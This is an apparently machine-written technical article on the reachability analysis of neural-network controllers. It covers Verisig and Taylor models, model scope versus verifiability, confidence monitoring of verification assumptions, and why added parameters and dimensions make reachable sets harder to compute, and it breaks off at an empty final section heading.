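# Model scope and verifiability in the reachability analysis of learned controllers

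## What reachability analysis proves about a learned controller

Reachability analysis is a method of formal verification, which means proving, rather than testing, that a system behaves as it should. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard) defines it as computing the set of states that a dynamical system can reach from any of its possible initial states, under any admissible inputs and parameter values. An engineer describes the system in equations, and a program computes the set. If the set contains no dangerous state, this proves that the system, as the equations describe it, is safe.

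Since the late 2010s, researchers have applied reachability analysis to learned controllers. A learned controller is a neural network that turns observations into control actions. Engineers train it from data or by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. Nobody writes its rules by hand, and people can't tell from its weights what it will do in a situation that never came up in training, so a proof is attractive. But the proof covers only the equations that model the system. A real car has worn tyres and sensor errors, and the proof applies to the car only as far as the equations account for them.

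### The closed loop

The mountain car, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, is a small but complete example. A car in a valley has to reach the top of a hill. Its engine is too weak to climb directly, so it must first back up the opposite slope and gather speed on the way down. In *Verisig*, Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2019) trained a network for this task with two hidden layers of 16 neurons each.

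The car's state consists of its position *p* and its velocity *v*. Let it stand still at *p* = −0.5. The sensors measure the state, and in this version of the exercise they report both numbers exactly. The network takes the measurement as input and returns an action *u* between −1 (full power to the left) and 1 (full power to the right). Suppose it returns −1. The next state then follows from two equations:

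- next position = *p* + *v*
- next velocity = *v* + 0.0015*u* − 0.0025 cos(3*p*)

The term with *u* is the engine's push, and the cosine term is the slope's pull. With these numbers, the new velocity is about −0.0017. The position is still −0.5 because the car started at rest, but one cycle later it will be about −0.5017. The sensors measure the new state, the network returns a new action, and the cycle repeats.

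The controller, the physical system and the sensors form a closed loop, in which each affects the next over time. A slightly wrong reading changes the controller's action, which changes the car's state and therefore the next reading, so checking the network alone does not show whether the car is safe. Tools that bound a network's output for a given range of inputs existed by 2019, but Ivanov and colleagues point out that most could not represent the nonlinear equations of a typical physical system, and so could not analyze the whole loop.

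Larger examples have the same form. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a cruise-control problem in which a network receives a car's own speed, its distance from the car in front and three related numbers, and sets the acceleration every tenth of a second. The car in front suddenly slows down. The question is whether the gap stays above a safe distance for the next five seconds, from every starting position and speed within stated ranges.

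### Reachable sets and over-approximation

A simulation answers that question for one starting state at a time, and even many simulations can still miss rare behaviour. In *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan simulated a small system with four operating modes from 5,000 random starting points, and one mode appeared in only 6 of the runs. They also report more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a safety violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily.

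Reachability analysis follows all the runs together. The reachable set at time 0 is the set of allowed starting states. The set at time 1 contains every state the loop can reach from there in one cycle, the set at time 2 contains every state it can reach in one more cycle, and so on. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) gives this step-by-step definition. The engineer then compares the sets, up to some time limit, with the states the system must avoid or reach.

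No program can compute these sets exactly for nonlinear systems in general. Chen and Sankaranarayanan explain in their review that whether a nonlinear system ever reaches an unsafe state is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every such system. This is true even of some systems that only switch between constant rates of change, if they have three or more variables. Over a fixed number of steps, the obstacle is more practical, because each pass through the network and the equations of motion bends the set into a more complicated shape, and soon no compact description fits it.

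Programs therefore compute an over-approximation, a set of a simpler shape that always contains the true reachable set and is usually larger. For example, if the mountain car starts at rest anywhere between −0.5 and −0.48, and a tool has bounded the network's action between −1 and −0.9 for all those positions, then the velocity after one cycle is between about −0.00183 and −0.00153. A tool that stores the result as a rectangle includes every combination of a position and a velocity in these ranges, such as position −0.5 with velocity −0.0018. No run reaches that state after one cycle, because a car that starts from −0.5 cannot exceed a leftward velocity of about 0.00168.

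Because of this surplus, the method can fail to certify a safe model, but it never certifies an unsafe one. If the computed set contains no unsafe state, neither does the true set, which lies inside it, so the model is certainly safe. If the computed set does contain an unsafe state, that state may belong to the true set or only to the surplus, and the computation does not show which.

Chen and Sankaranarayanan analyze a program that controls an insulin pump. For one version of the program, the analysis proves that the patient's blood glucose stays below 260 mg/dl for 24 hours. For another version, the analysis fails to prove this, which leaves open whether any simulated patient's glucose would reach that level.

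### How Verisig and other tools compute the sets

Verisig, a tool by Ivanov and colleagues, turns the network into a hybrid system, which older reachability tools can already handle. A hybrid system has a finite number of modes, each with its own differential equations, and switches modes when its variables meet a stated condition.

The conversion uses a property of the sigmoid, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which each neuron in these networks applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. The sigmoid's slope is σ(1 − σ), so it depends only on the sigmoid's value. Ivanov and colleagues introduce an artificial time *t* and follow the quantity *g* = σ(*tx*). This quantity equals 0.5 for every *x* at *t* = 0, changes at the rate *x* · *g*(1 − *g*), and equals σ(*x*), the neuron's output, at *t* = 1. One mode of the hybrid system runs these equations for all the neurons of a layer at once. A jump then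 forms the weighted sums for the next layer and resets *t* to 0. A network with *L* layers of *N* neurons each becomes a hybrid system with *L* + 1 modes and 2*N* states, not counting a clock and an output variable. The car's own clock does not advance during this computation.

Verisig combines this hybrid system with the equations of the car and passes the result to Flow\*, an existing tool that encloses reachable sets with Taylor models. A Taylor model consists of a polynomial that approximates the shape of the set and an interval that bounds the approximation error.

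For the mountain car, Ivanov and colleagues split the starting positions from −0.6 to −0.4 into 13 intervals and verified each one separately, because the network acts very differently from different starting points, which caused large approximation errors over the whole range. On 12 intervals, the tool proved that the car climbs the hill with a reward of at least 90, the average score at which the exercise counts as solved. Each proof took about 8 to 24 minutes. On the interval from −0.6 to −0.59, the proof failed. This did not by itself show that the controller fell short, but the researchers then confirmed that it did when they found that a car started at −0.6 ended with a reward of 88.

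Later tools skip the conversion. *POLAR* (2021) carries Taylor models through the network layer by layer. Ordinary Taylor models need smooth functions, but many networks use the ReLU, which has a kink at zero, so POLAR approximates it with Bernstein polynomials, which do not require smoothness. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes, sets whose points are polynomials in a few bounded variables. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) describes its procedure. In each control cycle, CORA first encloses the network's possible outputs for the current reachable set, and then the motion of the physical system under those outputs.

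Sasaki and colleagues report on a yearly friendly competition in which developers run such tools on shared problems. The 2026 competition had 12 problems and four entrants, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. Verisig and NNV had entered in earlier years. Taylor models are still in use, since CROWN-Reach relies on the Flow\* library for the physical system and JuliaReach has its own Taylor-model library.

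### The model and the real system

All these tools need a complete mathematical model of the closed loop. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) lists seven parts of such a model.

| Part | What it contains | In the mountain car |
|---|---|---|
| State space | every state that the equations can describe | all positions and velocities, with the time step |
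| Starting states | the states in which a run may begin | positions from −0.6 to −0.4, at rest |
| Observation space | every reading that the sensors can give | a reported position and velocity |
| Action space | every action that the controller can take | engine power from −1 to 1 |
| Controller | the network, which maps an observation to an action | the trained network |
| Dynamics models | a set of functions, each of which gives the next state from the present state and the action | the two equations above, perhaps with a second pair for a steeper hill |
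| Measurement models | a set of functions, each of which gives the observation from the state | a function that reports the state exactly, perhaps with others that add an error |

The dynamics models and measurement models come in sets because the engineer often cannot tell which function is correct. Each choice of a starting state, a dynamics model and a measurement model produces one trace, the sequence of states the system goes through. The model is safe if every trace has the required property. That property may be that a vehicle always keeps its distance from an obstacle, or that the mountain car is at the top by a given step. In this literature, "safe" therefore sometimes means only that the system completes its task in time.

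Verification often fails for a whole model but succeeds for part of it. Ruchkin and colleagues call a restriction on the states, dynamics models or measurement models an assumption. An assumption is sufficient if the tool completes the proof under it. For the network that Ivanov and colleagues trained, assuming that the car starts between −0.59 and −0.4 is sufficient, given the equations of motion and exact sensors.

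Ruchkin and colleagues compare this model with the real system, which runs in the world or in a detailed simulator. The two have the same kinds of state, observation and action, and the same controller. The network's parameters are known and the tool analyses them directly, so the model contains an exact copy of the network, even if people cannot interpret it. But the engineer does not know the functions that govern the real vehicle's dynamics and sensors, and can only propose functions that seem close.

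The proof therefore shows that the real system is safe if it starts in one of the assumed states, its motion follows one of the assumed dynamics models, and its measurements follow one of the assumed measurement models. If any of these conditions fails, the system may still be safe, but the proof no longer guarantees it. Ruchkin and colleagues note that a new proof is very hard to obtain while the system is running. The mountain car's proofs took minutes for each small interval, which is usually too long for a moving vehicle to wait.

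Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, state the same limit for automated cars: the system is provably safe as long as somebody keeps checking, during operation, that the model is correct. They also compare formal methods with simulation and road tests, and rate formal methods lowest of the three for model realism. They attribute this to scalability. A simulator can include a lot of physical detail because it computes one run at a time, whereas a verification tool has to enclose all possible runs at once.

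To make the proof apply more often, an engineer can widen the model's scope, which is the set of behaviours it can produce over all its starting states, parameters and equations. But a wider model generally takes more parameters and makes the computation harder. Newer tools still face this difficulty. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between precision and scale, in which highly precise methods scale poorly. Ruchkin and colleagues ask that a model account for most of what the real system safely does, and that a tool still be able to prove the model safe under an assumption of useful size. The engineer has to weigh these two demands when deciding how much of the real system's behaviour the equations should cover.

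## A verified model must cover safe behaviour and stay provable

Ruchkin and colleagues (2021) define these two demands by whether a run of the real system lies inside the model. A run lies inside if the model can produce its trace. For example, if the mountain car's engine has lost a tenth of its power, the car's run lies outside a model with equations only for the healthy engine.

### Safety relevance and verifiability

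A model is safety-relevant, up to a bound *e*₁, if a real run outside it has a probability of at most *e*₁ of being safe:

P(safe | outside the model) ≤ *e*₁

An engineer meets this condition by building a model that covers the real system's safe runs, so that most of the runs outside it are unsafe. If 100 real runs lie outside the model and 10 of them are safe, the model is safety-relevant up to *e*₁ = 0.10, and a departure from the model is good evidence of danger. If 90 of the 100 were safe, an operator would learn very little from a departure.

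A model is verifiable if a tool can prove it safe under an assumption that still permits a useful range of runs. Without the requirement of a useful range, almost any model would qualify. For example, assuming that the mountain car starts at the top is sufficient to prove that it reaches the top, but no controller is needed in that case.

Even a sufficient assumption of useful size may exclude many safe runs, so Ruchkin and colleagues also define safety relevance for assumptions. An assumption is safety-relevant, up to a bound *e*₂, if a run that lies inside the model but violates the assumption has a probability of at most *e*₂ of being safe:

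P(safe | inside the model, assumption violated) ≤ *e*₂

For the mountain car, the sufficient assumption excludes starting positions below −0.59. The car misses the required reward from −0.6, but the failed proof does not show how often it does so from the other excluded positions. If it misses the reward from nearly all of them, the assumption is highly safety-relevant. If it misses the reward only from a few positions close to −0.6, most of the excluded runs are safe and *e*₂ is close to 1.

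Both bounds describe the real system, so a verification tool cannot compute them from the model. The engineer has to estimate them from real or simulated runs, and the estimates apply only to similar conditions. A vehicle that moves from calm water into a strong current may have a different *e*₁, even though its model and proof have not changed.

For systems with discrete states, an engineer can sometimes find an assumption that excludes no safe behaviour. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a method that separates the perception component, which estimates the state of the surroundings, from the rest of the system. The method represents the rest as a graph of states and transitions, with one error state for violations of the safety property, and then deletes the error state and all transitions into it. The remaining graph is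 the weakest assumption, which a perception component satisfies exactly when the whole system has the property. Reachability tools for nonlinear systems give no such guarantee. They over-approximate the reachable states, so the assumptions they can verify often exclude some safe runs too.

### Two extreme models

A model that contains every conceivable behaviour is trivially safety-relevant, with *e*₁ = 0, because no real run lies outside it. But it also contains every possible crash, so no tool can prove the whole model safe. An engineer might get a proof by assuming that the vehicle follows one particular set of equations, but this only moves the restriction from the model to the assumption. A safe run that does not follow those equations then counts towards *e*₂ instead of *e*₁.

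A model with zero sensor noise, like the one that Ivanov and colleagues verified for the mountain car, is at the other extreme. Exact readings make verification easier, because the tool follows only one reading for each state. But real sensors always have some error, so every real run lies outside the model, and the proof, though correct, never applies to the real car. If 90 of every 100 real runs are safe, *e*₁ cannot be lower than 0.90.

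*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) has a similar example, about a program that checks every input to a neural network and warns of possible errors. If the program is so strict that it warns about every input, the network is safe but performs badly. Likewise, an operator who stopped the mountain car whenever a reading was slightly wrong would never let it get up the hill.

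### Models that cover every real run

Some researchers require models to be reachset-conformant, which is a stricter standard than safety relevance. A model meets this standard if, at every time step, its reachable set contains every output that the real system can produce. Any output that is unreachable in the model is then also unreachable in reality. Lützow and Althoff (2024) note in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* that this condition is necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties from a model to the real system.

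This condition applies to each time step separately, whereas Ruchkin and colleagues consider whole traces. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, show the difference with a pendulum at rest. A single disturbance moves the pendulum's angle by either *a* or −*a*, and the angle then stays the same for the next step. The model can therefore produce the readings *a*, *a* or −*a*, −*a*, and the reachable set at each step is {−*a*, *a*}. A real pendulum that gave the readings *a*, −*a* would stay within both reachable sets, although the model cannot produce this trace. Trace conformance, a stronger condition, requires the model to reproduce every output trace of the real system.

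A model that contains every behaviour is conformant but useless, so these researchers also keep the model small. Lützow and colleagues start with given equations and add sets of possible errors in the starting state, inputs, motion and measurements. A linear program then finds the set sizes that make the model's reachable sets as small as possible while still covering every measured run. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, a study of a car's brake system, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) point out that engineers learn less from safety verification when the reachable sets are excessively large.

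Lützow and Althoff acknowledge that, because measurements are finite, engineers can check conformance for the runs they have recorded but cannot prove it in general. The 2026 work on uncertainty sets therefore adds bounds on the probability that the model also covers unmeasured runs.

Conformance and safety relevance differ mainly in how they treat unsafe runs. If the real system sometimes crashes, a conformant model has to include the crashes, and a tool can prove the model safe only under an assumption that excludes them. A safety-relevant model can omit them. This suits learned controllers, which often fail under some conditions, but someone then has to check during operation whether the system has left the model.

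### How likely is safety when the assumptions fail?

A run can violate the assumptions behind a proof in two ways. It may lie outside the model, or it may lie inside the model but violate the assumption under which the tool completed the proof. By Theorem 1 of Ruchkin and colleagues, if the assumptions fail in either way, the probability that the run is safe is at most *e*₁ + *e*₂.

To prove this, divide the safe runs on which the assumptions fail into those outside the model and those inside it:

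P(safe | fail) = P(safe and outside | fail) + P(safe and inside | fail)

At most a fraction *e*₁ of the runs outside the model are safe. Every outside run counts as a failure of the assumptions, so the safe outside runs make up at most *e*₁ of all failures. By the same reasoning, the safe inside runs make up at most *e*₂ of all failures. Adding the two bounds gives the theorem.

Consider 1,000 imaginary runs of a vehicle, with *e*₁ = 0.10 and *e*₂ = 0.06:

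| Type of run | Runs | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the model, assumption met | 800 | 800 |
| Inside the model, assumption violated | 100 | 6 |
| Outside the model | 100 | 10 |

The proof guarantees that all 800 runs in the top row are safe. The assumptions fail on the other 200 runs, of which 16 (8%) are safe. Theorem 1 gives a bound of 16%.

The law of total probability gives a tighter bound, which is an addition to the theorem and not a result of Ruchkin and colleagues. Let *w* be the share of failures that lie outside the model. Then:

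P(safe | fail) = *w* · P(safe | outside) + (1 − *w*) · P(safe | inside, violated) ≤ *w* · *e*₁ + (1 − *w*) · *e*₂

The right-hand side is a weighted average of *e*₁ and *e*₂, so it cannot exceed the larger of them. The probability of safety is therefore at most max(*e*₁, *e*₂), which is 0.10 in the example instead of 0.16. No smaller upper bound holds for every *w*, because all the failures might be of the kind that is more often safe. The improvement matters most when both numbers are large. If *e*₁ and *e*₂ are both 0.5, their sum is 1, which doesn't restrict the probability of safety, but their maximum still limits it to 0.5.

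### A larger model can be less safety-relevant

Extending a model to cover more of the real system's behaviour does not always make it more safety-relevant, as the following example, again an addition to the paper, shows. Suppose that 100 real runs lie outside a model and 10 of them are safe, so that *e*₁ = 0.10. An engineer then extends the model to cover 80 of the unsafe runs. Of the 20 runs still outside, 10 are safe, so *e*₁ has risen to 0.50.

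The vehicle is as safe as before. Only the group of runs over which the engineer calculates the probability has changed. The 80 unsafe runs are now inside the model, so any sufficient assumption must exclude them. If it excludes nothing else, the assumptions still fail on the same 100 runs, 10 of which are safe, so the probability of safety after a failure is still 0.10. However, both the sum and the maximum of *e*₁ and *e*₂ now give a bound of 0.50. The extension has not made the proof apply to any more runs, and it has given the tool more behaviour to enclose.

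Suppose instead that the engineer extends the original model to cover 8 of the 10 safe runs. Of the 92 runs still outside, 2 are safe, so *e*₁ falls to about 0.02. Covering more safe behaviour helps only if the tool can also prove it safe. If the larger model makes the over-approximation so loose that the proof fails for those 8 runs, the engineer has to exclude them by an assumption. They then count as safe runs that violate the assumption, so the assumptions again fail on 100 runs, 10 of which are safe.

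### Confidence in the assumptions and confidence in safety

Ruchkin and colleagues use these definitions to decide how much an operator can trust a proof during operation. While the vehicle moves, programs called monitors estimate how likely each assumption is to hold. A formula combines these estimates into a confidence *C* between 0 and 1. The TEA Lab at the University of Florida describes the general approach as verifying as much as possible at design time and then monitoring the probability of safety at run time.

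Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the event in question occurs. For example, among all the occasions on which *C* is 0.8, the assumptions should hold in 80% of cases. Two quantities measure departures from this:

- The expected calibration error is the average of |*C* − P(event | *C*)|. It counts confidence that is too high and confidence that is too low.
- The conservative calibration error is the average of max(0, *C* − P(event | *C*)). It counts only confidence that is too high.

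Suppose the confidence is 0.7 on half of all occasions, and the vehicle is safe on 85% of those. On the other half, the confidence is 0.9 and the vehicle is safe on 84%. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.06, so the expected calibration error is 0.105. Only the gap of 0.06 comes from overconfidence, so the conservative calibration error is 0.03.

The monitors estimate whether the assumptions hold, but an operator wants to know whether the vehicle is safe. Theorems 6 and 7 connect the two. Theorem 7 concerns overconfidence and needs only a sufficient assumption. Whenever the assumptions hold, the proof guarantees safety, so at every level of confidence the vehicle is safe at least as often as the assumptions hold:

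P(safe | *C*) ≥ P(assumptions hold | *C*)

*C* cannot overstate the left-hand side by more than it overstates the right-hand side, so the conservative calibration error for safety is no larger than the one for the assumptions. An earlier position paper by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, described confidence in the assumptions as a lower bound on the probability of safety. They observed that a violated assumption does not by itself endanger the mission, but the bound is useful only if it is close to the true probability.

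Theorem 6 concerns that closeness and requires safety relevance. At each level of confidence, the difference between the two sides of the inequality is the share of runs that are safe even though the assumptions fail. Averaged over all levels, this difference equals P(fail) · P(safe | fail), which by Theorem 1 is at most *e*₁ + *e*₂. The expected calibration error for safety therefore exceeds that for the assumptions by at most this amount. The actual excess is often much smaller, because the assumptions may fail only rarely. In the example with 1,000 runs, 16 are safe even though the assumptions fail, which adds at most 0.016 to the error.

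The model with zero sensor noise shows why the two theorems need different conditions. Its assumptions never hold in reality, so a monitor perfectly calibrated to them always reports a confidence of 0. If 90% of real runs are safe, the monitor's expected calibration error for safety is 0.90, but its conservative calibration error is 0 because it is never overconfident.

### False alarms and missed violations

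A model with a narrow scope therefore causes false alarms, in which confidence is low although the vehicle is safe, but the guarantee remains sound. If an operator in the 1,000-run example stopped the vehicle whenever the assumptions failed, 16 of the 200 stops would be unnecessary. With the zero-noise model, the operator would stop every run, and 90% of the stops would be unnecessary. False alarms are safer than missed crashes, but a vehicle that keeps abandoning its task is of little use.

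Engineers can remove some false alarms without changing the model. In their position paper, Ruchkin and colleagues list six assumptions for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. Requiring all six to hold would often make confidence needlessly low, because some matter only in certain situations. If the vehicle has detected an obstacle, the assumption that it misses no obstacles is irrelevant for the moment. If it has detected none, the accuracy of its distance to an obstacle does not matter, because the controller does not use it. The researchers therefore propose a logical formula that checks only the assumptions relevant to the current situation.

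Theorem 7 limits overconfidence about safety only if the monitors are not overconfident about the assumptions. The position paper gives two reasons the underwater vehicle's proof might stop applying: particles in the water may degrade the sonar images, or a strong current may change how the vehicle responds to commands. If the monitors checked only the sonar, a current could push the vehicle into an obstacle while the confidence remained high. Even a monitor that checks the right assumption cannot compare the measured distance to an obstacle with the true distance, which is unknown during operation, so it can only estimate the probability that the error is within the assumed limit.

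*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues that when a model lacks a variable or has the wrong structure, better calibration of its probabilities cannot recover a hazard it does not represent. The system therefore has to check at run time whether the critical assumptions still hold. ModelPlex, described in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), builds such checks from the verified model. Its monitors compare the observed motion and control actions with the safety-critical part of the model. As long as the two agree, ModelPlex combines the results of the checks with the original proof to obtain a proof about the real system.

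Monitoring can protect a narrow proof from misuse, but it cannot make the proof apply to more runs. To cover more runs, the engineer has to extend the model or the assumption to more of the system's safe behaviour. According to Ruchkin and colleagues, a more safety-relevant model generally needs more parameters, dimensions and branches, which make it less verifiable because the over-approximated reachable sets become looser and take longer to compute.

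## Why added parameters and dimensions make reachable sets harder to compute

In the mountain car's equations, the number 0.0015 is the strength of the engine. Suppose an engineer wants the proof to cover engines that have lost up to a tenth of their power. The strength is then an unknown constant θ between 0.00135 and 0.0015. The next velocity now depends on θ as well as on the position and velocity, so the engineer makes θ a third state. The position equation stays the same, and the other two are:

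- next velocity = *v* + θ*u* − 0.0025 cos(3*p*)
- next θ = θ

The new state, θ, never changes, but the tool has to carry it through every step. The starting set, which was a line of positions, becomes a rectangle of positions and engine strengths. The velocity equation is also harder to enclose, because it now contains θ*u*, a product of two uncertain quantities, instead of 0.0015*u*, where only *u* was uncertain.

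### Splitting a larger starting set

For the mountain car, Ivanov and colleagues had to split only the range of starting positions. When several quantities are uncertain, the engineer may have to split the range of each one, and the numbers of pieces multiply. If each range is split into 20 pieces, three quantities require 20³ = 8,000 verification runs and four require 20⁴ = 160,000. If each run takes a minute, one processor needs about 5.6 days for three quantities and 111 days for four. Splitting the range of an unknown constant multiplies the number of runs by 20, just as it does for a quantity that changes over time.

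Engineers reduce the number of runs by splitting only the dimensions that need it. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) compares six verification tools. One of them, immrax, splits the starting positions of a small robot into a 15 × 15 grid, or 225 cells. The robot's heading and speed need no splitting because both start at exactly zero. Splitting a range of starting speeds into 15 as well would raise the total to 3,375 cells.

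Methods that sample points also need many times more of them with each added dimension to cover the state space equally densely. Akinwande and colleagues, in their paper on FABRIC, tested BURNS, a tool that samples states to find those from which a system is certain to reach a target. On a rotating body with six states, BURNS struggled to find any such points, even with 50 million samples, the most that fitted into memory. An even grid of 50 million points in six dimensions has only about 19 points along each axis.

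### Polynomials with more terms

Each run also becomes more expensive. In Taylor models like Verisig's, as Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026) explain in *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, each state typically has its own polynomial at each step, and the variables are the starting values of all the states. A polynomial of degree *d* in *n* variables has up to (*n* + *d*)! / (*n*! *d*!) terms:

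| Variables | Terms at degree 4 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 15 |
| 4 | 70 |
| 8 | 495 |
| 9 | 715 |

If a model with eight states gains one unknown constant, each polynomial can gain 220 terms, and the tool needs one more polynomial. It may therefore have to store 6,435 coefficients instead of 3,960. With eight variables, multiplying two full polynomials takes about 245,000 products of terms, and with nine it takes about 511,000. Many coefficients may be zero in practice, which reduces these numbers.

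A lower degree saves terms, but whatever the polynomial leaves out goes into the Taylor model's error interval, which grows with every calculation. When a tool multiplies two Taylor models with polynomials *p*₁ and *p*₂ and error intervals *I*₁ and *I*₂, the product has at least the error interval

Int(*p*₁) · *I*₂ + Int(*p*₂) · *I*₁ + *I*₁ · *I*₂

where Int(*p*) is an interval that contains all the polynomial's values. If both polynomials range from −1 to 1 and both errors are ±0.01, the error of the product is ±0.0201. A product of ten such factors has an error of about ±0.105. Equations with more uncertain parameters tend to contain more products, so their errors grow faster.

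Le and colleagues encountered both problems with controllers that plan by gradient descent, which improves a sequence of future actions in small steps. The researchers analyze these controllers, which are not neural networks, with an extended version of Verisig and treat the planned actions as additional states. A simplified quadcopter that moves in a vertical plane has six physical states, and its plan of two rotor commands for each of four steps adds eight more. This would raise the number of possible terms in a degree-4 polynomial from 210 to 3,060, so the researchers handle physical states and planned actions separately where they can.

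Even so, the tool needed 4,237 seconds to enclose five seconds of flight, from starting positions that varied by only 0.00002 metres. For a cart that balances a pole, it needed 19,570 seconds. Counting the planned actions, the cart has ten states and the quadcopter has 14, but the cart's equations are more complicated and its plan is longer. One component of the gradient has 75 nonlinear terms for the quadcopter, while for the cart it is a fraction with 31,158 terms in the numerator. The number of states is therefore a poor guide to computing time unless one also looks at the equations.

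### Boxes around rotating sets

If a system's motion rotates a square set of states by 45 degrees at every step, the true set keeps its size. But a tool that stores sets as upright boxes has to enclose the tilted square in an upright one with sides √2 times as long. The tool then treats every point of the larger square as reachable, and rotates and encloses that square at the next step. After 10 steps, the box is (√2)¹⁰ = 32 times as wide as the true set and has 1,024 times its area.

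This growth is called the wrapping effect, and extra dimensions can make it much worse. If a system has four states that rotate in two separate pairs, the volume of the box quadruples at every step and is about a million times the true volume after 10 steps.

In a closed loop, the tool must compute the network's response to the surplus states as well as the truly reachable ones. This widens the computed range of actions, which enlarges the next set of states.

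The computed set grows especially fast if the tool does not track which action belongs to which state. Suppose the next *x* is *x* + *u* and the controller chooses *u* = −0.5*x*, which halves *x* at every step. A starting set from −1 to 1 shrinks to about ±0.001 after 10 steps. A tool that bounds the action separately computes a range of −0.5 to 0.5 for *u* and adds it to the range of *x*, so the actions that steady the real system only add uncertainty to the calculation. The computed set runs from −1.5 to 1.5 after one step and is about ±58 after 10.

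In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) used two methods to compute the states from which a rover might hit an obstacle. The rover has three state variables (two coordinates and a heading), and its network has two hidden layers of 128 neurons. One method, NNV 2.0, encloses the set in a box after each step, while the other uses a grid without such boxes. NNV's set was 1.9 times as large as the grid method's for a horizon of 0.5 seconds and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds.

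Zonotopes and polynomials can rotate with the set, so tools that use them suffer less from wrapping. But the error interval of a Taylor model is itself a box, and once it is large, the method works little better than plain interval arithmetic. A technique called shrink wrapping replaces such a Taylor model with a larger one that has no error interval. This loses some precision immediately but slows later error growth. According to Le and colleagues, existing versions of the technique lose far more precision in high dimensions, so they help less as a model gains states.

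### Unknown constants as noise

An engineer can avoid adding a dimension to the state by treating an unknown constant as noise, which may take a new value from its range at every step. This is sound, because the noise could take the same value every time, but the model no longer includes the constraint that the value stays constant.

The loss can be large. Let *x* start at 0 and follow

*x*(*k* + 1) = *x*(*k*) + (−1)^*k* · *c*

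where *c* is between −1 and 1. If *c* is constant, each step cancels the one before, and after 10 steps *x* is exactly 0. If *c* can change at every step, the 10 contributions may all point the same way, and *x* can be anywhere from −10 to 10. Without the alternating sign, a constant *c* would also give a range from −10 to 10, and the engineer would lose nothing by using noise. The loss depends on how far the effects of a constant cancel over time.

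The errors from a constantly weak engine partly cancel for the mountain car, which has to push left and then right. Suppose the car pushes left at full power for 20 steps, then right for 20 steps. If the engine is always a tenth too weak, the car gains too little velocity in each direction, and the two errors cancel if one ignores the slope. With noise that varies between steps, the engine might be weak only while the car pushes left, or only while it pushes right, so the computed velocity after 40 steps is uncertain by ±0.003. The slope complicates the real calculation, but it does not remove the extra combinations of errors that noise allows.

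Noise is a suitable model for influences that change over time, such as gusts of wind. Modelling a constant as noise widens the model's scope to include behaviour that the real system never shows. If any of that behaviour is unsafe, the proof fails, even if the real car is safe.

CLIPPER, a tool that Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett developed, can compute reachable sets in two ways. Its default method makes a new box after every step and discards all relations between steps and between states. A slower method keeps more of this information by bounding every later state with linear functions of the starting state and all the noise so far. Each step's noise therefore adds variables to the calculation. With four noisy states and 50 steps, the calculation has 4 + 4 · 50 = 204 inputs.

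### Models with several cases

Many models use different equations for different cases, such as one set for a car on a dry road and another for a car on ice. If the road condition stays the same for the whole run, the tool computes two sequences of reachable sets. If it can change at every step, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences after 10 steps and more than a million after 20.

Case distinctions can also arise when a reachable set crosses a boundary. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) study controllers that divide the state space into cells and take a single action in each. After each step, their verifier splits the reachable box wherever it crosses a cell edge, because the next action differs on the two sides. A box that crosses one edge on every axis splits into eight pieces in three dimensions and 64 in six. The verifier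 may merge pieces that end up in the same cell, but this makes the reachable set looser.

In their rover experiment, Lin and colleagues kept the pieces of NNV's reachable set separate instead of merging them. For a horizon of one second, this reduced NNV's set from 2.4 to 2.0 times the size of the grid method's set. Beyond about one second, the number of pieces grew so fast that the calculation became intractable.

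Each ReLU neuron in a neural network either outputs 0 or passes on its input, depending on the input's sign, so a network with 500 such neurons could in principle have 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations of cases. Only neurons whose input can have either sign over the current set add cases. On a benchmark with a simplified car, Akinwande and colleagues found seven of these out of 500 in the first pass, which leaves at most 128 combinations. A sensor can multiply cases in a similar way, as when each ray of a laser scanner may hit one of several walls.

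### Wider ranges

Widening the range of an existing parameter makes a model harder to verify, even if the engineer adds no states, noise or cases. Tools replace curved functions with simpler ones that hold over the whole range, and the error grows with the width of that range. For example, the tightest pair of parallel lines around *x*² over an interval of width *w* has a vertical gap of *w*²/4, so doubling the width from 0.1 to 0.2 quadruples the gap from 0.0025 to 0.01.

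An engineer can recover lost precision by cutting the range in half, but may have to do this on every uncertain axis. Halving every axis gives 16 pieces in four dimensions and 256 in eight.

The effect is more abrupt for a ReLU neuron, whose linear bounds are exact until its input range crosses zero. If the input lies between 1 and 3, the output equals the input, and a linear bound is exact. If the input lies between −1 and 1, the lowest straight line above the output rises from 0 at an input of −1 to 1 at an input of 1. At an input of 0, this line allows an output of 0.5, although the neuron outputs 0. A wider set of states makes more neurons' input ranges cross zero, which loosens the bounds on the controller's actions.

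### Why linear systems scale further

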